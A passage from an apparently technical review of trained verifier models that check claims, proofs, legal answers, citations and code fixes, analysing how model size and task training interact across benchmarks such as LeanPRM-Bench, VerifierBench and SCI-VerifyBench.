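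The 20.6-point gain probably overstates the value of written reasoning. The version trained without it scored barely higher than the untrained model, which suggests that its training went badly. AlignScore, with about a third as many parameters, reached 70.4% without written reasoning. With better training, the version that gave only verdicts might therefore have closed much of the gap.

SciFact, the set of biomedical claims, tests transfer to a new subject. ThinknCheck scored 64.7% there, while MiniCheck scored 50.0%, the same as a constant answer would get. The version of ThinknCheck without reasoning scored 21.7%. A verifier that lacked the relevant knowledge should score around 50% by guessing, so this result suggests reversed verdicts or outputs that the scoring counted as errors. The low score is therefore weak evidence for Rao and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning drives generalisation.

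ThinknCheck's training transferred less well to arithmetic. The team turned GSM8K problems into claims about quantities such as a total cost, and half of the claims had a wrong number. ThinknCheck scored 52.2% on them, close to chance. Adding 398 examples of this kind and 614 from SciFact to the training set raised accuracy on SciFact from 64.7% to 66.4%, and on the arithmetic claims to only 61.0%.

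The errors differed by subject. On LLMAggreFact, the model often accepted a claim because it reused words from the document, or failed to combine facts from several places. On SciFact, 41% of the model's errors came from excessive caution, and another third involved negation or time. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format and the verdict made the model more likely to accept claims that repeated the document's phrases, and lowered its balanced accuracy on LLMAggreFact from 78.1% to 74.2%.

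### Human-graded proofs

A proof has no final answer to compare with a reference, so the verifier must judge the argument itself. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) collected 5,062 model-written proofs of competition problems. Thirteen people with mathematical olympiad experience graded the proofs as correct or incorrect, and the team used these grades as rewards to train an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model.

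| Verifier | One judgement | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 8B model before training | 70.7% | 71.3% |
| 8B model after training | 83.8% | 88.1% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 81.8% | 84.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% |

The test has 292 proofs, so a gap of a few points between these verifiers could be due to chance. Pairs of human graders agreed on 90.4% of proofs, which implies that each grader is wrong about 5% of the time, so even a perfect verifier would score only about 95%.

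If the untrained 8B model failed because it couldn't solve the problems, as the knowledge hypothesis suggests, showing it the official solution should help a lot. The solution raised its accuracy with one judgement by 4.7 points, while training without the solution raised it by 13.1. The trained model gained nothing from the solution. Having a correct proof was evidently not enough for the model to recognise a flawed one.

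The training and test proofs came from the same collection, and Dekoninck and colleagues found that the trained model did less well on unfamiliar proofs, though still better than before training. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) tested a small classifier that worked from a numerical summary of each problem and proof. Without following any mathematics, the classifier scored 75.3% on this test, higher than the 8B model before training.

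An even simpler rule scored 65.1%, only slightly better than the 64% from rejecting every proof (36% of the test proofs are correct). It rejected a proof if the problem mentioned a triangle, and accepted the others only if the text contained a line of three dashes. Models often fail at geometry, and OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, use such lines to separate sections. A verifier trained on this corpus could learn these patterns.

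Mahdavi and colleagues then trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the corpus and tested it on two other datasets. The first had 204 proofs from 2025 competitions, and the second had solutions to 19 hard problems, half with right final answers and half with wrong ones. The table compares the effect of training with that of changing the prompt.

| Verifier | Proofs: precision of acceptances | Proofs: correct ones accepted | Final answers: precision of acceptances | Final answers: correct ones accepted |
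|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, standard prompt | 22.9% | over 99.9% | 60.4% | 67.4% |
| Trained, standard prompt | 54.0% | 94.6% | 62.6% | 17.2% |
| Untrained, stricter prompt | 57.6% | 87.1% | 64.9% | 15.5% |

After training, the model accepted about 75% fewer flawed proofs and still accepted nearly all the correct ones. But a stricter prompt had much the same effect without training. On the final-answer problems, both training and the stricter prompt made the model reject most correct solutions, with little change in precision.

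For those problems, the signal-detection formula also shows that training raised the threshold, from about 0.1 to 1.3, without improving separation, which fell from about 0.6 to 0.3. Some of the extra rejections may be justified, because a right answer can follow from a faulty argument. Still, Mahdavi and colleagues concluded that training had mainly improved calibration and the ability to spot signs of poor style, such as missing justifications, rather than mathematical judgement.

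The prompt search by Naik and colleagues, described earlier, also raised a general 35-billion-parameter model to the level of frontier models on proof checking without training it. A trained verifier that beats a general model that was given one ordinary prompt may therefore have learned something that better instructions could have supplied.

Repeated judgements can add to the gain from training. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a trained 35-billion-parameter verifier that judges each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight verdicts are favourable. If a single pass accepted 98% of correct proofs and 70% of flawed ones, and the passes erred independently, eight passes together would accept about 85% of correct proofs and 6% of flawed ones. In practice the passes will share some errors, so the improvement will be smaller. The complete system scored 82.1 on the benchmark's version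 of F1, well ahead of GPT-5.5 on a held-out set, but this reflects both training and repetition.

### Labels from a proof assistant

Human grading is expensive, so *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used the proof-checking language Lean to label proofs automatically. Claude models wrote each step of a proof in both ordinary language and Lean. If Lean rejected a step, a second model call decided whether the mathematics or only the formal code was wrong. The team kept the proofs that Lean accepted and those with a mathematical error. In the proofs with an error, they labelled the first faulty step and every step after it as incorrect. They used the resulting 10,634 proofs to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reads only the ordinary-language version.

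They compared it with the same model trained on PRM800K, an older set of human-labelled solutions to mathematics problems. The last column gives the range of scores for four large general models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Each benchmark has its own measure, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B | Trained on PRM800K | Trained on LeanPRM | Large general models |
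|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 | 71.7–80.3 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 | 81.0–86.0 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 | 79.8–84.9 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 | 47.1–48.6 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 | 80.7–85.4 |

On the team's own benchmark, the trained 4B verifier matched some of the strongest models of 2026. On three of the four outside benchmarks it trailed all of them, by 14 points or more on IMO-GradingBench, a set of human-graded proofs of olympiad-level problems. Training had clearly improved the small model on most of these tests, but did not make up for the large models' other advantages. An 8B version trained the same way scored about the same as the 4B one on the team's benchmark.

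Part of the gain came from learning to answer in the required format. Unreadable answers count as wrong, so the untrained 4B model scored 37.1% on Hard2Verify, below the 50% it would have scored by always giving the same verdict.

The model trained on PRM800K did best on ProcessBench, whose short solutions resemble the model's training data. ProcessBench also counts a missing justification as an error only if the gap makes the solution invalid, whereas LeanPRM's labels are stricter. A verifier trained under one rule can therefore score lower under the other without being worse at mathematics.

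LeanPRM's own labels are also uncertain. In an audit, Claude Opus 5 checked 30 supposedly faulty steps from each of the two most common classes of error, and judged 13 of the 30 to be sound in each class. Together, these classes cover about half of the faulty proofs. The same procedure labelled the home benchmark, so a model trained on such labels could score well there by reproducing the labelling errors. In one run, all four large models disagreed with the benchmark's labels on the same 26 of its 200 proofs, and some of those labels may be wrong.

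Learning to solve problems did not produce a better verifier. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen3-4B to find final answers, which raised its accuracy on new problems from 30.0% to 47.5%. Its score on LeanPRM-Bench stayed at 48%, and it did slightly worse than the untrained model on all four outside benchmarks. Similarly, Tmax-9B in the terminal study became considerably better at doing tasks but hardly better at recognising successful attempts.

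The improvement in checking helped only a little when the verifier had to choose a proof. Given 16 attempts at an olympiad-level problem, the LeanPRM verifier picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice. The verifier trained on PRM800K picked a correct one 33.2% of the time. It accepted about 79% of all the proofs, although only about 30% were correct, so it accepted most of the wrong ones.

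## Experiments that vary model size and training data together

A small trained verifier that matches a large general model shows that training can make up for size, but not whether a large model would gain as much or more from the same training. To find out, researchers need to test a small and a large model, each with and without the training.

### Separating size from training

Call the scores of the small and large models *S*₀ and *L*₀ before training, and *S*₁ and *L*₁ after it.

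| | Small model | Large model | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without task training | *S*₀ | *L*₀ | *L*₀ − *S*₀ |
| With task training | *S*₁ | *L*₁ | *L*₁ − *S*₁ |
| Effect of training | *S*₁ − *S*₀ | *L*₁ − *L*₀ | |

The interaction is (*L*₁ − *S*₁) − (*L*₀ − *S*₀). If it is positive, size helps more after training, so the two reinforce each other. If it is zero, their effects add together. If it is negative, size helps less after training, so training partly substitutes for size.

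Zheng and colleagues' explanation is that developers have not optimised models for checking. This predicts a positive interaction, with *L*₀ − *S*₀ near zero and *L*₁ − *S*₁ clearly above zero. If size did not matter, both differences would be near zero. A study that tests only general models can't distinguish these possibilities.

Zheng and colleagues tested two model sizes with and without verifier training, but the sizes are close together. On SCI-VerifyBench, Qwen3-4B scored 74.4% and Qwen3-8B scored 74.5%, while the team's trained verifiers of the same sizes scored 85.4% and 86.3%. The effect of size was therefore 0.1 points without training and 0.9 with it, an interaction of 0.8 points that chance could easily produce. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so its margin of error is about 1.4 times that of each difference if they vary independently, or roughly 2.4 to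 3.4 points for 2,500 items.

The sign of an interaction between model size and training can also depend on how improvement is measured. Suppose training cuts a small model's error rate from 40% to 20% and a large model's from 20% to 10%. The small model gains 20 percentage points of accuracy and the large one gains 10, so the interaction is negative when measured in points. It is zero when measured by the share of errors removed, because training halves both models' errors.

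### Choosing answers to geometry problems

Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, compared trained verifiers of 7 and 32 billion parameters on 184 hard geometry problems, whose reference solutions take at least four steps. A 7B model wrote 16 solutions to each problem. The verifier read each solution and gave a probability that its final answer was right. The system then grouped the solutions by answer and chose the answer with the largest total

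Σ *p*ᵢ^α,

where *p*ᵢ is the adjusted probability for solution *i*, and α, set on separate problems, controls how much more a confident verdict counts. The percentages below are the share of the 184 problems on which the chosen answer was right. They are not the share of correct verdicts on individual solutions.

| Method of choosing | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Most common answer (majority vote) | 42.93% |
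| Untrained 32B verifier | 47.83% |
| Trained 7B verifier, average of three training runs | 53.44% |
| Trained 32B verifier, average of two training runs | 57.61% |
| Perfect choice | 79.35% |

The training set had 31,701 solutions, each labelled by whether its final answer was right. Yue and Qu estimated that this in-domain data added roughly 10 to 11 points at either size. The 32B model's gain is over an untrained verifier, but the 7B model's is over majority vote, because the comparison has no untrained 7B verifier in the same role. Such a verifier would probably not score far above majority vote. Yue and Qu tried six training-free methods, including asking the model to check its own solutions, and none beat majority vote by three points with statistical significance.

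If an untrained 7B verifier did only as well as majority vote, size would add 4.9 points without training and 4.2 with it, so the two effects would be roughly additive. If it did somewhat better, the interaction would be slightly positive. This experiment therefore can't show whether size and training reinforce each other.

The advantage of the larger trained verifier is uncertain. The 4.17-point gap amounts to fewer than eight of the 184 problems. Both 32B runs scored higher than all three 7B runs, but none of the six pairwise differences was statistically significant. Yue and Qu also did not complete the three runs that their planned test required. Part of the gap may reflect a newer model generation, because the 7B verifier is a Qwen2.5 model and the 32B verifier is a Qwen3 model. The team had also used these 184 problems repeatedly while developing the system.

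Yue and Qu also reported how often a right solution received a higher score than a wrong one, a measure called AUC that does not depend on the decision threshold. It was about 0.81 for the untrained 32B verifier, 0.92 for the trained 7B verifier and 0.93 for the trained 32B verifiers. If the scores follow the normal distributions assumed earlier, the separation *d* is √2 × *z*(AUC), which gives about 1.2, 2.0 and 2.1. Training therefore improved the verifier's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones much more than going from 7B to 32B did.

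The choice of training problems also mattered. A 7B verifier trained only on easy and medium problems beat majority vote on the hard ones by 3.3 points, about a third of the gain from mixed training. On another 441 problems, most of which a specialised geometry program had failed to solve, the verifier with mixed training raised accuracy by 4.4 points, from 33.6% to 38.0%. This was less than half its gain on the original hard set.

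The training labels covered only the final answer, so a verifier could learn to recognise right answers without learning to check proofs. Yue and Qu asked GPT-5.4 to judge the reasoning in 195 solutions that reached the right answer on the harder problems, and it found adequate support for the answer in only 12. The geometry verifiers therefore test something different from the proof verifiers described earlier, which have to reject a right answer reached by a faulty argument.

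### Legal questions

Research on legal reasoning gives more direct evidence that larger verifiers benefit more from training. In *Evaluating the Role of Verifiers in Test-Time Scaling for Legal Reasoning Tasks*, Romano, Schwarz and Giofrè (2025) used seven reward models to choose among Llama models' answers to multiple-choice questions. A reward model scores either a whole answer or each step in it.

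| Reward models | Sizes | What they score | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own | 8B, 70B | Whole answers | General and legal |
| Skywork-Reward | 8B, 27B | Whole answers | General |
| VersaPRM | 8B | Steps | Several subjects, including law |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 7B, 72B | Steps | Mathematics |

The questions came from five benchmarks: COLIEE Task 4, with two possible answers per question; the MBE bar exam and LEXam, with four; the law questions in SuperGPQA, with eight; and LEXam-32, with 32. In best-of-N, the simplest method, a Llama model wrote several answers and the reward model picked one. The team also used step scores to guide a tree search, which extends promising partial answers.

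Romano and colleagues trained their 8B and 70B models on identical data, and the 70B model did better. Legal training gave the 8B model little advantage over general reward models, but the 70B model beat them on many of the benchmarks. The team concluded that the benefit of legal training grows with model size. These results favour the view that size and training reinforce each other over the view that size does not matter after training.

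The evidence for an interaction between model size and training data is weaker than the evidence for size, because one of the four combinations is missing. The largest general reward model that scored whole answers had 27 billion parameters, so the legal 70B model had no general counterpart of its own size. Some of the legal model's lead may come from its extra parameters rather than its legal training. The general models also came from a different developer and had different general training data.

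When models score steps, size can outweigh relevant training. VersaPRM, which was trained on legal material, did better than the mathematics model of similar size. But the 72B mathematics model produced the largest gains from tree search when small Llama models wrote the answers. The team's legal 70B model, which was not trained to score steps, also guided the search better than VersaPRM.

Majority vote was hard to beat. The table shows the average relative gain over it when each method had a budget of 16 answers.

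| Method and reward model | Llama 3B answers | Llama 8B answers | Llama 70B answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, VersaPRM 8B | +2.94% | +0.16% | +1.56% |
| Best-of-N, legal 70B | +4.46% | +2.22% | +1.20% |
| Tree search, mathematics 72B | +4.00% | +2.00% | −0.06% |

In two other set-ups, best-of-N with Skywork 27B and tree search with VersaPRM, only the 3B Llama model beat majority vote on average, by about 1.4%. The 8B and 70B models gained nothing or did slightly worse.

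The legal 70B model's average gain of 1.20% on the largest Llama model's answers came almost entirely from one benchmark. It gained 10.2% on LEXam-32 and 0.6% on the bar exam, but lost 1.3% on LEXam, 1.4% on COLIEE and 2.1% on SuperGPQA. Without LEXam-32, the average would be a loss of about 1%. Romano and colleagues suggest that voting works less well with 32 options because the answers are more scattered. Accuracy on LEXam-32 was around 20% in their tuning runs, so a relative gain of 10% is about two percentage points. A better verifier may therefore make little practical difference when voting already works well.

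### CompassVerifier on its home benchmark

*CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a better test for answer checking because all its sizes come from one model series, Qwen2.5, and it also tests the models before fine-tuning. The 96,832 fine-tuning examples consisted of 54,420 responses from many models to existing test questions, 24,294 synthetic examples based on common verifier errors, and 18,118 examples containing formulas rewritten in different forms.

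The team tested the results on VerifierBench, which it built through the same process. The models gave a verdict without reasoning first.

| Measure and model | 7B | 32B | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, untrained Qwen2.5 | 57.9% | 63.8% | +5.9 |
| Accuracy, CompassVerifier | 87.5% | 90.8% | +3.3 |
| F1, untrained Qwen2.5 | 42.1 | 42.2 | +0.1 |
| F1, CompassVerifier | 83.4 | 87.7 | +4.3 |

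Training raised accuracy by 27 to 30 points at 7B and 32B, far more than size did. The interaction between size and training is −2.6 points for accuracy but +4.2 for F1. It is also positive when measured by the share of errors removed, since going from 7B to 32B removed about 14% of the untrained model's errors and 26% of the trained model's. A claim that size and training reinforce each other therefore needs to specify the measure.

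The untrained scores are also too low to represent ordinary checking. Liu and colleagues removed every item on which the 7B, 14B and 32B Qwen2.5 models agreed, because they considered such items trivial. As with the filter for SCI-VerifyBench, this limits the average accuracy of the selecting models to about 67%, or slightly more because the models could also call a response invalid. The three models averaged 59.7%. The filter could also have compressed the differences between them, which makes the measured effect of size before training unreliable.

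Qwen3-8B scored 59.1% on VerifierBench when it gave only a verdict and 85.6% when Zheng and colleagues let it reason. Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 71.0% and 88.4%, respectively. The larger model's lead was therefore about 12 points without reasoning and about three with it. The two teams also used different prompts, but the comparison suggests that reasoning can make up for much of what a small verifier lacks. A model without CompassVerifier's training might also achieve some of the same gain by reasoning.

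### The same trained models on other benchmarks

Zheng and colleagues later tested three sizes of CompassVerifier on several benchmarks with its default prompt. On two of those benchmarks, they also used the shorter prompt adapted from xVerify.

| Benchmark and prompt | 3B | 7B | 32B | Gain from 3B to 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerifierBench, default | 82.39% | 85.56% | 89.88% | 7.5 |
| SCI-VerifyBench, default | 76.92% | 76.28% | 78.00% | 1.1 |
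| SCI-VerifyBench, changed | 74.52% | 76.44% | 81.00% | 6.5 |
| VerifyBench-Hard, default | 86.60% | 87.50% | 88.30% | 1.7 |
| VerifyBench-Hard, changed | 79.30% | 80.30% | 84.70% | 5.4 |

The models and their training are the same in every row, yet the effect of size ranges from 1.1 to 7.5 points. The gain is well beyond its margin of error on VerifierBench. On SCI-VerifyBench, it is within the margin with the default prompt but exceeds it with the changed prompt. From the second row alone, a reader could conclude that size does not help even after training, although the third row, on the same items, suggests the opposite.

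The gain on VerifierBench is probably large partly because the training and test items share a task criterion. Under Liu and colleagues' rules, an unsimplified expression is wrong if the question asks for a simplified one, even when the two are equal. The same expression would be correct under SCI-VerifyBench's looser criterion. A larger model that learned the VerifierBench rules more thoroughly would therefore score higher on VerifierBench but could score lower on SCI-VerifyBench.

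The selection of items for SCI-VerifyBench also worked against the 32B version, because it was one of the five models used to select them and the 3B and 7B versions were not. This could hide a real effect of size. The 32B version scored much higher in later evaluations, but there are no matching scores for the smaller versions.

The amount of reasoning also differed between benchmarks. CompassVerifier wrote a single token per verdict on VerifierBench but around 160 to 210 on SCI-VerifyBench with the default prompt. If reasoning narrows the gap between sizes, as it seems to for Qwen3, this could explain part of the contrast. It doesn't explain the result on VerifyBench-Hard, where increasing model size added only 1.7 points even though the verifiers also wrote a single token with the default prompt.

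Larger versions were less affected by the changed prompt on both benchmarks, but this does not always happen. Liu and colleagues tried another unfamiliar prompt on VerifyBench-Hard, and all three sizes scored between 86% and 87%. With CompassVerifier's own prompt, accuracy rose from 87.4% for the 3B version to 89.7% for the 32B version, so the unfamiliar prompt reduced the effect of size.

### Three sizes with and without proof training

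Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues ran the complete design in 2026, with three sizes of Qwen3 instead of two. They trained each on their Lean-labelled proofs for the same number of updates. The table gives the scores before and after training, and as before, each benchmark has its own measure.

| Benchmark | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 22.7 → 54.0 | 48.2 → 74.7 | 45.7 → 75.0 |
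| Hard2Verify | 3.6 → 61.8 | 37.1 → 72.8 | 52.4 → 66.7 |
| ProcessBench | 3.2 → 34.9 | 74.3 → 74.9 | 79.5 → 79.3 |
| PRMBench | 3.5 → 27.7 | 42.5 → 47.4 | 47.6 → 48.0 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 48.4 → 58.4 | 53.8 → 66.4 | 58.4 → 67.2 |

On every benchmark, the smallest model (0.6B) gained more from training than the largest (8B), so the interaction between size and training is negative. Training may have replaced some of the benefit of size, but much of the small model's gain must have come from learning to give usable answers, since it scored only 3.6% on Hard2Verify before training.

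Formatting probably matters less on IMO-GradingBench, because the untrained 0.6B model scored close to the 50% that giving the same verdict every time would achieve. The 8B model led the 0.6B model on this benchmark by 10.0 points before training and 8.8 after, so the effects of size and training were roughly additive, as they may have been in the geometry study.

Training did not make up for every difference in size. On ProcessBench, the trained 0.6B model scored less than half as high as the untrained 4B model. Above 4B, more parameters brought little consistent benefit. After training, the 8B model was within a point of the 4B model on three benchmarks, 4.4 points ahead on ProcessBench, and 6.1 points behind on Hard2Verify.

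The published uncertainty reflects variation across three rounds of verdicts from each model but not across training runs, so retraining could change these small gaps. Training every model for the same number of updates may also favour some sizes over others. The largest model tested has 8B parameters, so the experiment can't show whether a much larger Qwen3 model would benefit more from the same proofs.

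### Citations and software repairs

A similar plateau appeared in citation checking. In *SemanticCite*, Haan (2025) trained three sizes of Qwen3 to decide whether passages from a cited paper support the claim that cites it. The possible verdicts were supported, partially supported, unsupported and uncertain.

| Trained model | Accuracy | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 50.00% | 75.15% |
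| Qwen3 4B | 66.36% | 83.64% |
| Qwen3 8B | 66.07% | 83.93% |

Weighted accuracy gives partial credit for near misses, such as calling a supported claim partially supported. Both measures improved clearly from 1.7B to 4B and then levelled off. The 16-point gain is too large to put down to chance, but the test had only 112 items, so a real difference of several points between 4B and 8B could go undetected.

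The 4B model's small lead in accuracy may not be real. Its score of 66.36% corresponds to 73 correct answers out of 110 and to no whole number out of 112, which suggests that the calculation left out two outputs. The 8B model's score corresponds to 74 correct answers out of 112.

GPT-4.1 supplied all the labels, so the scores measure agreement with that model rather than with human readers. Haan found that the untrained Qwen3 models were substantially less accurate and often failed to follow the required format, but gave no scores for them. Without those scores, the study shows how size affected trained verifiers but not whether training changed that effect.

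The effect of size can also depend on which model's work the verifier checks. *SWE-Lego* (2026) describes verifiers with 8 and 30 billion parameters, trained to choose among a model's attempts to fix software problems. The two verifiers chose about equally well among an 8B model's attempts, but the larger one chose better among a 32B model's, especially when there were more attempts to choose from. The paper attributes this to the 32B model's subtler errors, which fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that strong solvers' mistakes are harder to catch.

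More training data helped with the 8B model's attempts. Verifiers trained on about 18,000 attempts picked a successful fix from 16 candidates 49.6% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those trained on 6,000. Unlike the 8B verifier, the 30B verifier in *SWE-Lego* started from a model specialised in code. It also uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, fewer than the dense 8B one. Its advantage on the stronger model's attempts could therefore come from its earlier training in code as well as from its size.
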